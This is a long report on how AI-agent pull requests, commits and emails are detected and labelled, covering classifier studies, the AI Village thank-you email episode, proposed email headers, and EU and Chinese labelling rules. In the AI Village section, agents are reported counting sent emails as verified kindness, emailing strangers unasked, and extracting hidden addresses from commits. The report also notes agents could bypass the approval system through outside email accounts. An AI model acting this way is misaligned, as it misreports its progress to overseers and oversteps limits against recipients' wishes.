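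The classifier reached an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's answers that are right, with recall, the share of real cases it finds, and is high only if both are high. The score is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, so it mostly reflects Codex, which supplied 65% of them and was, along with Copilot, the easiest agent to recognise. Recall for Claude Code was only 57%, mostly because the classifier mistook its pull requests for Devin's.

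Ghaleb suggests that maintainers could use such models to flag likely AI work and enforce their policies, but the experiment doesn't support this. Every pull request in it came from one of the five agents, and the classifier had to choose among them. It would therefore attribute a pull request that a person wrote to an agent too.

The agents' own labels may also have helped. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a later study, points out that a trailer turns a one-line commit message into one with several lines. Removing the labels cut the share of multi-line messages from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. Whether a message had several lines was the most important feature in the first study, which concluded that Codex stood out for its long, detailed commit messages. *AgenTag* found instead that Codex's messages are unusually short.

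*AgenTag* therefore removed trailers, links to agent sessions, standard templates and the agents' names before training. When the model used only the text of pull requests and commits, this lowered the average F1 surprisingly little, from 0.973 to 0.947. Claude Code was the exception, with its F1 falling from 0.717 to 0.446. Removing Claude Code's label therefore makes its work much harder to recognise, while Copilot, for example, can still be recognised by patterns such as the commit called "Initial plan" that opens 97% of its pull requests.

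*AgenTag* also tested whether a classifier could tell agents' pull requests from people's. It used 6,618 pull requests that the AIDev collection lists as human and trained the classifier on equal numbers of human and agent pull requests. F1 was 0.89 with all the evidence and 0.85 with only the title and description. In the hardest test, on projects that had both kinds of pull request but that the classifier had never seen, F1 was 0.81. With the code alone, it was only 0.65.

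The classifier therefore identifies agents mainly by how they describe their work. This is a problem for a project like web-platform-tests, which requires senders to write the description themselves but makes the label in the commit optional. A sender who follows the rule and leaves out the label removes much of the evidence that a detector would use.

Ghaleb found explicit traces of AI in 334 (5.0%) of the pull requests classed as human, such as a co-author line or a "Generated with" notice under a person's account. The classifier, which wasn't given those traces, rated 693 of the "human" pull requests (10.5%) as more likely an agent's work than a person's. About 19% of the 693 had a trace, compared with 5% of the whole group, so the rating is some evidence of AI use. But nobody can check the other 81%. Each could be undisclosed agent work or the work of a person who writes like an agent,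 so the study can't establish how often the classifier mistakes a person's work for an agent's.

### How many people a detector would accuse

A test with equal numbers of agents and people also makes a detector look better than it would in a project where agents are rare. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) used realistic proportions. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established projects, including commits made before coding agents existed, and identified the work of Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules by their labels or accounts. They then hid those labels and tested several detectors on 2.7 million recent commits, of which agents had made 5.9%. They tested each detector only on projects it had not trained on.

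Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detectors scored the agent commit higher about 86% of the time. But a maintainer has to judge each commit on its own, which requires a cut-off score. With a cut-off chosen in advance, the most precise detector found 49.7% of the agent commits, and only 33.2% of the commits it flagged came from agents.

In 10,000 commits at that rate, agents would have made 590 and people 9,410. The detector would flag 293 of the agents' commits and miss 297. If those 293 are 33.2% of all flags, there are about 883 flags, and the other 590 are on human commits. That is only 6.3% of human commits, but there are so many human commits that wrong flags outnumber correct ones two to one.

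The balance depends heavily on how common agents are. The next table keeps the detector's error rates fixed and changes only the agents' share of 10,000 commits.

| Agents' share | Agent commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 5.9% | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 20% | 994 | 502 | 66% |
| 50% | 2,485 | 313 | 89% |

Without labels, a maintainer doesn't know what share of commits come from agents and so can't tell which row applies. The detector also misses half of the agent commits in every row.

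The effect on people is worse than a 6.3% false positive rate per commit might sound. Among 100 contributors who never use AI and make ten commits each, about 48 will have at least one commit flagged if the detector's mistakes fall at random. If it instead flags either all of a person's commits or none, about six people will have all ten flagged. The actual number of people flagged is probably somewhere in between, because people have steady writing habits.

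Writing long commit messages is the habit most likely to cause trouble. In a typical project, the median message was 73 words for Claude Code and 10 for humans. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, one detector picked out the Claude Code commit only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Enforcing a rule with such a detector would do the most harm to people who explain their changes carefully. Anyone trying to avoid detection could tell the agent to write short messages, and Ghaleb likewise warns that one instruction to write in a plain, human style could lower accuracy.

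Human messages have also been getting longer since before agents arrived, which makes length less useful for telling the two apart. Detectors can also miss commits from new tools. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, a detector with a cut-off chosen for the other agents found 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Detection of Copilot's commits worsened and recovered within about a year, possibly because Copilot's standard wording appeared in fewer commits for a few months.

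OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a large general-purpose model, was given 16 examples and ranked commits about as well as the purpose-built detectors did on the same sample. If agent commits were as common in the sample as they are in practice, about 14% of the commits it flagged would have been the work of agents.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. The human group consists of commits without a known label, so some of the flags counted as wrong may have been correct. The detectors may also do worse on hidden agent work than on the agent commits in the test, which originally had labels, because someone who wants to hide an agent may also edit its messages. Horikawa and colleagues recommend using such scores only to decide what to review first. Even then the gain is modest, since reviewing the 1% of commits that one detector scored highest would have found about 5% of the agents' work.

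A high overall score can hide low precision. The detector with 33.2% precision had a weighted F1 of 0.919 on the same commits, because most of them were written by humans and the detector correctly did not flag most of those.

### What a rule can do about silence

Torvalds objects to the kernel's labelling rule because people who send AI slop won't label it. This is a weak argument against having a rule, because it relies on the assumption that everyone who sends unlabelled work is hiding something.

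The 334 pull requests with AI traces under people's accounts had the evidence in plain sight, so most of their senders were probably not trying to hide it. Other senders may use an agent that adds no label by default, or may not know that anybody wants one. A project can reach all of these people with little effort through a clear rule, a question in the pull-request form or a line addressed to the agent.

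Maintainers could sort their queues more easily if more of these senders labelled their pull requests. According to GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, AutoGPT, a popular agent project, had around 150 open pull requests when one of its maintainers spoke to GitHub, and agents had written a large share of them. On awesome-mcp-servers, the emoji took 21 pull requests out of the main queue in a day. If the maintainer's guess is right, the agents' share of that queue fell from 73% to 42%. That is still high, but he could spend much more of his time on pull requests from people.

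A labelling rule also lets maintainers close a pull request because the sender didn't disclose an agent's work. Without the rule, they would have to argue about the code. Projects can strengthen the rule by requiring every sender to answer a question about AI use, as PicoClaw does with its three levels. A sender who skips an optional label can say they forgot, but one who ticks "no AI" on an agent's work has made a false statement. Software can check that the sender answered, but not whether the answer is true.

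AI use is still hard to prove when the sender leaves no trace of it. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed his comment. The contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines as they typed. The commits had no labels, and the available evidence doesn't settle who was right.

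The maintainer could have avoided that argument by refusing the change for its size. LLVM's procedure is similar. When a contribution doesn't seem to comply with the policy, maintainers can send a standard reply asking the sender to justify why the change is valuable enough to review. LLVM suggests making the change smaller, simpler or more useful. The reply mentions tool-generated content, but the maintainer doesn't have to prove that the sender used a tool, and a sender who didn't use one doesn't have to prove it.

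Penalties such as bans deter only people who value their account. Someone who runs many agents can open another account and try again. Nesbitt (2026) offers a partly humorous set of rules for agents, which forbids them to resubmit a declined contribution "from the same account or another". An agent told to get the change accepted by any means may never read that rule, and its operator can override it.

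To deal with such senders, projects need measures that apply to everyone. Hora and Robbes list several already in use. Some projects limit how many pull requests a contributor may open, require approval before someone may contribute, or close new pull requests automatically. Lazygit, a program for using Git, and PocketBase, a small database server, have stopped accepting pull requests from outside. These measures don't depend on a label or a detector, so contributors can't avoid them by lying about using AI.

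They do shut out honest beginners, who have no record to show and may have only one fix to offer. LLVM asks newcomers to start with small contributions that they fully understand. A reviewer can read ten lines quickly whoever wrote them, and the sender's answers to a few questions will often show whether they understand the code, which a label can't show.

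## Emails written and sent by agents

A software project can set conditions for the pull requests it accepts, but people can't easily do the same for email, because any person or agent with their address can write to them. In December 2025, a group of agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to strangers. At least one recipient was furious even though the email had an AI label in five places.

### Thank-you notes from AI Village

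AI Village is a public experiment run by Sage, a non-profit. Agents built on several companies' models work towards a goal for a few hours each weekday, each with its own computer and Gmail account. On 22 December the organisers asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could. According to the project's own account, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), an act would count only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

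The agents sent thank-you emails and largely ignored that condition. They counted an act as verified once Gmail displayed "Message sent" and the email appeared in the Sent folder. The total had reached 157 by Christmas Day, while the account mentions only one confirmed warm reply, from a business that repairs cane chairs. (A language model wrote this part of the account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain errors.)

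One of the emails went to Rob Pike, who helped to create the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) used the project's logs to reconstruct how this happened. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, took Pike's address from a commit. Adding `.patch` to a GitHub commit's URL reveals the author's email address, even if their profile hides it. The agent then wrote several paragraphs of praise and clicked "Send".

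Pike's copy identified its sender in these ways:

- The subject began "From AI, Public".
- The sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5 Model".
- The address was `claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org`.
- The signature named the model and gave the project's web address.
- A notice at the end told him that he was interacting with an AI system and that the project publishes such conversations by default.

The subject line in the agent's log lacks the prefix "From AI, Public", and a screenshot of another agent's sent email shows neither the prefix nor the notice. The project's mail system therefore probably added both after the agent clicked "Send", so they didn't depend on the model including them.

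Pike wrote on the social network Bluesky that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. He objected to the AI industry's spending and environmental damage, and to its machines thanking him for striving for simpler software. He did not complain of being misled. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop," and Dan Abramov, another programmer, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness.

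AI Digest dates both of those complaints to 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, but according to the logs, the agent emailed van Rossum at 18:28 and Pike at 18:43. At least one of the times is wrong, so it is unclear whether the agent had read any complaint before it emailed Pike.

Only a few of the hundreds of recipients are known to have complained, and most didn't answer, so the reactions don't show how the typical recipient felt. Thank-you notes are also an extreme case, because much of their value comes from a person having taken the trouble to write them, and a label saying an AI wrote the note removes most of that value. A labelled reminder about an unpaid invoice would lose much less of its value.

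The labels also led some people to blame the wrong organisation. Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic would send such emails, although Anthropic had nothing to do with the experiment. The emails had its model's name on them, and few people outside the field would have heard of AI Village.

### What the project changed

On 26 December the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. They soon extended the ban to pull requests and comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, who co-created the project, told Willison that the organisers should probably have acted earlier, when the agents began emailing organisations while working on a goal to reduce poverty. In two weeks that autumn, four agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained errors, but the agents had invented most of the addresses, which limited the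 damage.

The organisers later replaced the ban with an approval system. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that the system began in April and that a bug lost the first day's requests. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that an agent must now submit the recipient and the text before it contacts a stranger. The organisers approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient, because they found that agents often overestimated this value or didn't consider it. Agents can still reply without approval to people who write to them.

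These changes address Willison's main objection, that agents were contacting strangers without human review. Better labels would not have addressed it. The approval system still depends on the agents following instructions, since an agent with a web browser could open a free email account elsewhere. Email from that account would bypass the project's mail system and would probably lack its automatic labels.

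### Agents that introduce themselves

Other agents have volunteered that they are AI. In August 2026 a developer posted a comment about a database program on Hacker News and received two sales emails from agents that had read it. JayJay notes in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* that both agents disclosed that they were AI and used no false name or stock photo. One offered research on competitors, and the other criticised the program's pricing and offered help with marketing.

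In early September the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from self-described agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. One agent complained that "there is no channel for a bot that wants to be labelled". It wrote that it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but that websites blocked it exactly as they would block a bot that didn't, and it concluded that the system rewards concealment.

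The argument is sound if an honest bot gains nothing, but the agent was mostly describing sign-up forms. It had more success with email, where by its own count receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages. The seventh failed because the agent's server lacked a record linking its numeric internet address to a name, which many mail servers require as a defence against spam. In this tiny sample, the AI label apparently didn't affect whether servers accepted a message.

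Nobody has verified the agent's claims, or even that it is an agent. When a reader suggested that a person might be behind such emails, Schneier answered "Possibly", though he thought both emails read like AI. A person could have a good reason to falsely label an email as written by an agent, because a security expert is more likely to publish a letter from an autonomous agent than the same letter from a human stranger.

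### Agents in a person's own mailbox

The AI Village agents had their own email addresses, much like agent accounts on GitHub. A recipient could block all of them by blocking one domain. Blocking an agent is much harder when it uses a person's mailbox.

*Agentic Email* (Fowler, 2026) describes reports of people giving an agent access to their email account. The agent reads everything, decides what to ignore, drafts some replies for approval and sends others by itself. If Dana Reyes sets up such an agent, Ola Lind might receive one email that Dana wrote, one that Dana approved after a quick look, and one that Dana has never seen, all from the same address. Unless the agent or its software adds a label, Ola can't tell them apart by the sender's name or address. If she blocks the address to stop the agent's emails, she also blocks Dana's.

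Some people don't want recipients to notice that an agent wrote an email. The writer Sloan calls the promotional emails generated by one prompt rude and dishonest. He accepts unsolicited emails if they are sincerely personal or sincerely impersonal, but he thinks nobody wants to hear from someone's AI bot, "least of all when it's pretending to be you". An honest label would remove the pretence, but he still wouldn't want the email.

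A visible label also cannot prevent an interruption, because the recipient has to look at the email to see it. A header could let software sort the message before the recipient sees it.

### The header for automatic replies

Email already has a header for messages that no person sent by hand. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, sets out how programs such as holiday responders should behave. It is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the technical standards for email, and is also known as RFC 3834. Its `Auto-Submitted` header has three main values:

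- `auto-replied` marks an automatic response to another message.
- `auto-generated` marks an automatic message that isn't a response, such as a nightly report.
- `no` means that the message isn't automatic.

Its main purpose is to prevent mail loops. Suppose Dana and Ola are both on holiday with automatic replies on. Ola's program replies to a message from Dana's account, Dana's program replies to that, and the exchange could continue until somebody's mailbox is full. Moore recommends that programs never respond automatically to a message with an `Auto-Submitted` value other than `no`. A holiday notice also shouldn't go to the same person more than once in several days, and the suggested default is seven days.

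The standard fits some agents surprisingly well for its age. Moore's definition of a "personal responder" includes a program that analyses and classifies a message sent to one person, then chooses a response accordingly. An agent that answers Dana's email without her involvement does roughly that, so its replies should have the value `auto-replied`.

But if agents followed the standard fully, two of them couldn't arrange a meeting. Dana's agent would propose Tuesday in a message marked `auto-generated`, and Ola's agent couldn't reply. If both agents ignored the header, they could agree on a time, but they could also keep replying to each other indefinitely. A simple filter for repeated messages might not catch this because a language model can word each reply differently.

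The header also describes how a message was sent, which doesn't reliably show who wrote it. A password reset email is automatic but needs no AI. An email that an agent wrote and Dana approved isn't automatic in the usual sense, even if she didn't change a word. A filter that moved all automatic mail out of Ola's inbox would hide his password resets but leave the agent's email there.

Software developers haven't used the header consistently either. In April 2024, twenty years after the standard appeared, contributors to the web framework Django were still working on *Add RFC 3834 Auto-Submitted header to emails by default* (2024), a proposal to mark emails from Django websites as `auto-generated`. A missing header is therefore weak evidence that a person sent the message.

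### A header that names the person responsible

Two Google employees have proposed headers specifically for agents. Chuang and Gustafsson (2026), in *Agent Attribution Header Fields*, argue that recipients should be able to tell that an agent sent an email and know who is responsible for it, so that they can ask that person to stop it. Their `Agent-of` header contains the responsible person's address:

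```
From: Scheduling assistant <assistant@example.com>
Agent-of: Dana Reyes <dana@example.com>
```

If several people are responsible, the header can list them all. An agent that creates another agent should pass these names on to it. A second header, `Agent-attribution`, holds encoded data for more complicated arrangements and is meant to be read only by software.

This would have helped with the confusion over AI Village, because angry recipients would have had a person's address instead of a model's name. However, that person might receive many angry emails.

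The proposal includes a check against false names. A sending domain can sign parts of an email with a cryptographic signature called DKIM. Software that uses the new headers must confirm that a valid DKIM signature covers them and comes from the same domain as the responsible person's address. If an agent at `example.com` named someone at another company as the responsible person, the email would fail this check.

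The check is weaker for free email services, where millions of unrelated people share a domain. An agent with an account there could name any other user and the domains would still match, so the service would have to check the name before signing. Chuang and Gustafsson warn that the headers are only claims by the sender and don't make a message trustworthy.

Neither `Auto-Submitted` nor `Agent-of` clearly covers AI-written email that a person sends. This table applies the definitions to five common cases:

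| Email | `Auto-Submitted` | `Agent-of` |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday notice | `auto-replied` | Absent |
| Password reset | `auto-generated` | Absent |
| Agent's unsolicited email | `auto-generated` | Present |
| Agent's reply, sent without review | `auto-replied` | Present |
| Agent's draft, sent by a person | Absent or `no` | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because the proposal defines the header to mean that an agent sent the message, but later calls the agent the message's creator.

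The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that the IETF has not endorsed. Its first version appeared in June 2026, and it will expire on 21 December unless somebody updates or replaces it. It is intended for publication as an experiment, outside the IETF's working groups.

In the August 2025 mailing-list discussion *Structured Email and AI Agents*, participants also considered headers such as `From-Agent` and `To-Agent`, which would show whether a message came from Dana or her assistant and whether it was meant for Ola or his. One participant suggested that the old `Sender` header might be enough. It identifies whoever sends a message on the author's behalf, such as a secretary, much as Git records a commit's committer separately from its author. Abaris (2026) proposed an `AI-Disclosure` header in *AI Content Disclosure Header*, but it is for web pages, and that version of the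 proposal expired in August.

Some companies already label agents' emails without a standard. MultiMail, which provides email for agents, puts a signed statement in its own header, `X-MultiMail-Identity`. According to MultiMail's *Machine-Readable AI Disclosure for Every Email Your Agent Sends*, the statement identifies the operator and describes how much human oversight the agent has. MultiMail signs it separately because the company that delivers its email can't include custom headers in the DKIM signature. An `Agent-of` header sent the same way would fail the check that Chuang and Gustafsson require.

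MultiMail claims that recipients can use its signature to prove that an email was AI-generated without trusting the sender. They still have to trust MultiMail, since the signature proves only that MultiMail made the statement. The header also doesn't help recipients whose software doesn't check for it, and ordinary forwarding would usually remove it.

### Who would use the label

A mail provider could show a badge beside labelled messages, move them to a separate folder or treat them as spam. Chuang and Gustafsson leave this choice to the receiver. They work for Google, which runs Gmail, but their proposal doesn't commit Gmail or any other provider to displaying the headers or filtering on them. Researchers could test a provider's behaviour by sending new accounts pairs of emails that are identical except that only one has the header, then comparing where they arrive and how they look.

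As with pull requests, how email services treat labelled messages would affect how many senders use the label. Sending all labelled email to the spam folder would discourage labelling most. Showing a badge would harm honest senders less, though recipients might still ignore a labelled email from a stranger.

Labels also can't show how much email AI writes, since so many agents need not add one. An estimate could instead come from running a detector over a sample of emails, but it would need a correction for the detector's mistakes. If *t* is the share of AI-written emails that the detector flags and *p* is the share of human emails that it wrongly flags, then:

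AI-written share = (flagged share − *p*) / (*t* − *p*)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of a sample of emails, and we estimate that it catches 50% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 6% of human-written ones. The AI-written share is then about 9%. If the false positive rate is really 9%, the estimate falls to about 2%, and if it is 3%, the estimate rises to about 15%. A small error in this rate can therefore matter more than the size of the sample. The result would also depend on where the emails came from, because spam is weak evidence about messages between colleagues.

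### Disclosure on the IETF's own lists

The IETF does much of its work by email, and its participants disagree about AI. In February 2026, some of them discussed whether authors should disclose AI use in Internet-Drafts. In *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*, Bob Hinden liked the idea of disclosure in drafts but thought it probably shouldn't apply to emails. John Levine expected the people with the worst AI-written drafts to lie about using AI.

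*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) began with a dispute over one person's emails. Chong Feng, who isn't a native English speaker, had used AI to express his ideas. Stephen Farrell recognised the style and stopped engaging. He looks for signs such as excessive praise, long blocks of text and replies that arrive too quickly for a person to have written them. If he thinks a message is mostly AI output, he can't be confident that he is having a discussion with the sender, and he considers it rational to ignore the message as he would spam.

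Feng says he reads the original messages, decides what he thinks, has AI draft the English, revises the draft until it expresses what he meant, and sends it himself. Labelling his emails only "AI-generated" would group them with those of people who let a model choose the argument. If he instead stated that he had formed the position himself and used AI for the English, that would answer Farrell's main concern, provided Farrell believed him.

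The two still disagree on some points, but both want the IETF to develop guidelines. Farrell also accepts that ignoring such emails won't work if most participants start using AI, or if the tools improve until he can no longer recognise their style.

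## Labelling laws in the EU, China and California applied to agent text

Guidelines from the IETF would bind only the people who take part in its work, but the EU, China and California have laws that require some AI labels. These laws mainly target deepfakes and chatbots that pass for people, so it is not obvious what they require of an agent that writes code, emails or reports.

Three invented items will serve as test cases:

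- A commit: Dana Reyes has a coding agent fix a bug, and the agent uploads the commit to a public repository.
- A sales email: an agent at Dana's company writes to Ola Lind, who has never heard of the company, and offers him software. Nobody reads the email before it goes out.
- A report: an agent writes ten pages on the safety of the local drinking water. Dana skims them for five minutes, and the company publishes the report on its website.

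### Article 50 and its start dates

The EU's AI Act deals with labels in Article 50. The European Commission's *Article 50* gives the current wording, which includes three duties that affect text:

1. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.
2. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated.
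3. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system for professional purposes. If Dana's company bought its agents, the vendor is the provider and the company is the deployer. If the company built the sales agent itself, the company is both. Dana is neither, because under the law the company holds these roles when an employee follows its instructions.

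In July, the European Commission explained how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus amendments postponed only the duty to mark text, and only for systems already on the market by that date, whose providers have until 2 December to comply. In October, for example, an agent launched in September has to mark its text, but one launched in June doesn't yet. Both have to tell people that they are AI. It is less clear which deadline applies when a vendor puts a new model into an old agent.

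Deployers got no extra time. They don't have to go back and label texts they published before August, but if Dana's agent wrote the water report in July and the company published it in September, the third duty applies. (The Omnibus also changed how the Commission assesses codes of practice, which matters less here.)

### The agent has to introduce itself

The guidelines apply the first duty to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate contracts, and they list coding agents among their examples. Vendors often can't know in advance whether an agent will write to a person. When they can't, the European Commission wants them to build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

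Under the Commission's guidelines, the agent should also disclose the person it is acting for. That would give Ola roughly the same information as the proposed `Agent-of` email header, but where he can see it. Article 50 requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The Commission justifies the extra disclosure by the need for accountability, but a court could find that the guidelines go beyond the law.

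For an email, the guidelines suggest an AI label at the top. They also list several things that aren't enough by themselves:

- a machine-readable mark that the recipient can't see
- a notice in the terms and conditions or in a web address
- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a statement that the system "uses LLMs", without explaining what that means for the user

Neither a hidden header nor a sender name like "Scheduling assistant" satisfies the first duty. The thank-you email that infuriated Rob Pike would probably have satisfied it, because its subject line began "From AI" and its signature named the project behind it. Article 50 protects people from being misled about what is writing to them, while other laws govern whether a company may email strangers at all.

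The duty covers only direct interaction. If a support worker has an AI tool draft a reply, checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the worker. But the worker must have "properly reviewed" the text, and a company isn't exempt just because somebody could have stepped in. In Dana's mailbox, the email she wrote needs no label, and the one she never saw does. Whether the one she approved after a quick look needs a label depends on whether that look counts as a proper review, and the guidelines define review in detail only for published text.

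The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to those where an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. A code-assistance chatbot that only professional developers can use doesn't have to identify itself as an AI, because its users have no reason to expect a human. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a volunteer maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger.

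This matters for agents that work under a person's login. If Dana's agent opens a pull request in her name and answers the maintainer's questions by itself, the maintainer is talking to an AI but has good reason to think he is talking to Dana. The first duty seems meant for this situation. If Dana reads his questions and writes the answers herself, he is talking to her, even if the agent wrote all the code.

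### Marks for text, but not for source code

The second duty applies to the output, whoever sends it. It exempts systems that help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input. According to the guidelines, text needs no mark if a tool only corrects its grammar, slightly polishes its wording or converts its file format, but a summary must be marked, as must a paraphrase that changes style, structure and meaning.

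The final EU guidelines exempt translations from marking. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the rules, lists them among the changes that need marking, which seems to be a mistake. The exemption would be hard to apply to someone like Chong Feng, who had AI put his ideas into English for the IETF's mailing lists. Translating his finished text is exempt, but writing paragraphs from his rough notes would create new content. Any duty to mark the result would fall on the maker of the tool, not on Feng.

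The second duty does not cover source code, which the guidelines define as text in a programming, markup or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or run. The exclusion may also cover comments and "contextual information" in ordinary language, if they form an integral part of the code. The Commission reasons that the duty exists to help people tell AI content from human content, and that code is meant for machines to process.

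That description fits open-source code poorly, because maintainers read the code line by line before they accept it. Several kernel maintainers read it differently when they know that an LLM wrote it. The exclusion probably matters little to them, though, because they want a plain statement of the agent's role, and the second duty would only have given them a hidden mark that needs special software to detect.

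Commit messages are harder to classify, and the guidelines don't mention them or pull request descriptions. A commit message explains the code and Git stores the two together, so it looks like contextual information. But the program runs without it, and only people are meant to read it. A pull request description is even further removed from the code.

For agents in general, the European Commission distinguishes output that people perceive from everything else. An agent's reasoning steps, web requests and messages that only another agent will read need no mark. Two scheduling agents could therefore exchange unmarked proposals, as long as the messages don't also appear in an inbox that a person reads.

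### Why plain text gets only one kind of mark

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 on how to mark text, which Article 50 doesn't specify. Companies that sign it can rely on its measures to show that they comply. Those that don't sign have to show by other means that their measures are adequate, and according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they may get more requests for information.

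The code treats text in three ways, as Orrick describes it:

| Text | Required marks | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|
| In a file format, such as Word or PDF | Signed metadata and a watermark | Anyone |
| Free-form, over 200 tokens | A watermark | The provider may admit only verified experts |
| Under 200 tokens | None | Nobody |

The metadata must record whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and it must include a digital signature and a timestamp. IPTC, which develops metadata standards for the news industry, thinks the only existing technology that fits this description is C2PA, a standard for signed records of where a file came from. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, has no file to hold the metadata.

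A watermark is part of the text itself. A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several reasonable choices for each. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice this, but software with the key can count how often the text uses tokens from the favoured half.

Suppose the model picks from that half 60% of the time, while a human writer, who doesn't know the key, does so 50% of the time. In a text of *n* tokens, the expected surplus is 0.1*n*. The standard deviation for human text is 0.5√*n*, so:

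surplus in standard deviations = 0.1*n* / 0.5√*n* = 0.2√*n*

With 200 tokens, the watermarked text should have about 120 favoured tokens, compared with 100 for a human text. A human text would reach 120 by chance about 0.3% of the time. With 50 tokens, the expected counts are 30 and 25, and a human text would reach 30 about 10% of the time. A detector using these cut-offs would miss nearly half of the watermarked texts at either length. A stronger preference would make the watermark easier to detect but would push the model towards worse word choices.

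The code's threshold reflects this problem with length. Watermarking also requires text in which the model can choose between different wordings, which a list of part numbers or a long quotation doesn't allow. Unlike metadata, a watermark survives copying and pasting, but it weakens as someone rewrites the text.

With a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, many sales emails would be too short to need a watermark. PLMJ's *The transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) gives the threshold as 200 characters, which is about 35 words. Claude Code's typical commit message in Horikawa and colleagues' data had 73 words, so it would be long enough to need a watermark under the character threshold but not under the token one. PLMJ is probably wrong, because Orrick and Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) both give the threshold in tokens, and watermarks work on tokens.

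Even if a long email has a watermark, its recipient may have to ask someone else to check it. Because detection in free-form text is unreliable, the code lets providers restrict detection to authorities, researchers, media and fact-checkers. But the guidelines require providers to make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. The Commission nevertheless judged the code adequate, so signatories can presumably rely on the restriction until better methods are available.

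The restriction should prevent some false accusations, but it leaves the visible label as nearly the only way to identify emails and other plain text as AI-generated.

Software that sorts email can't make much use of these watermarks yet, because each vendor can have its own method and a filter might have to try one detector after another. According to Freshfields, signatories must make their detection methods work together by 2 February 2027. They could do this with, for example, a shared detector or a public marker in the content that shows which detector to use.

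Article 50 doesn't forbid users from removing a mark, but signatories to the code promote such a ban in their terms of use, according to PLMJ. Services that only pass content on, such as code hosts and mail providers, have no labelling duty under Article 50, so a code host that drops a label during a squash merge doesn't break this law. The Commission still "strongly" encourages such services to preserve marks.

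### Is five minutes a review?

Dana's water report falls under the third duty if it is a published text that informs the public on a matter of public interest. The guidelines count a text as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, so a text on a company website qualifies, but a business email or an internal report doesn't. The Commission's list of matters of public interest includes public health and environmental protection, and is broad enough to cover a publicly traded company's report to investors. The duty doesn't cover a consultant's advice to one client or a fantasy novel.

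No label is necessary if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A company can easily meet the second condition by taking responsibility and naming a contact, but the first is harder to meet. The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, including at least a check of the facts. It does not count spell-checking, automated review or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement".

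On that reading, spending five minutes on ten pages doesn't count as a review, so the company has to label the report. If a colleague who knows about water treatment had checked the figures and conclusions, the company could have published it without a label, even though an agent wrote every word. The exception would no longer apply if an agent rewrote a section after her approval.

The label has to be visible when a reader first encounters the report, without any special tool, so the signed metadata in the PDF wouldn't be enough. The company can use the code's EU icon, which contains the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. An early draft of the code would have required deployers to classify content as fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. The final code doesn't require this, although it offers separate icons for generated and modified content. Deployers therefore avoid the argument about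 thresholds that has occupied the kernel developers, but readers learn less about how much of the content AI produced.

It would be hard to catch a company that only skims a text and then claims the exception. The code requires its signatories to identify who holds editorial responsibility and to document their review process, but, as Freshfields points out, they don't have to record each review. An authority could find a thorough description of the process but no record of whether Dana spent five minutes or five hours on the report. An obvious factual error in the report might be the best evidence that Dana only skimmed it.

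The strict standard also comes from the guidelines. The law itself refers only to "a process of human review", so a company might persuade a court that a lighter check is enough.

### China: metadata, platforms and a ban on removal

China's rules have applied since 1 September 2025. They are in the *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other authorities issued in March 2025, and in a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The rules cover text and require two kinds of label.

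The first is a visible notice. A service that writes or converses like a human must put it at the beginning, at the end or at a suitable point in the text, or display it next to the text on the screen. If users can copy or download the result, the file must contain a visible notice too. If a user asks for a copy without one, the service may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling, and it must then keep a record for at least six months.

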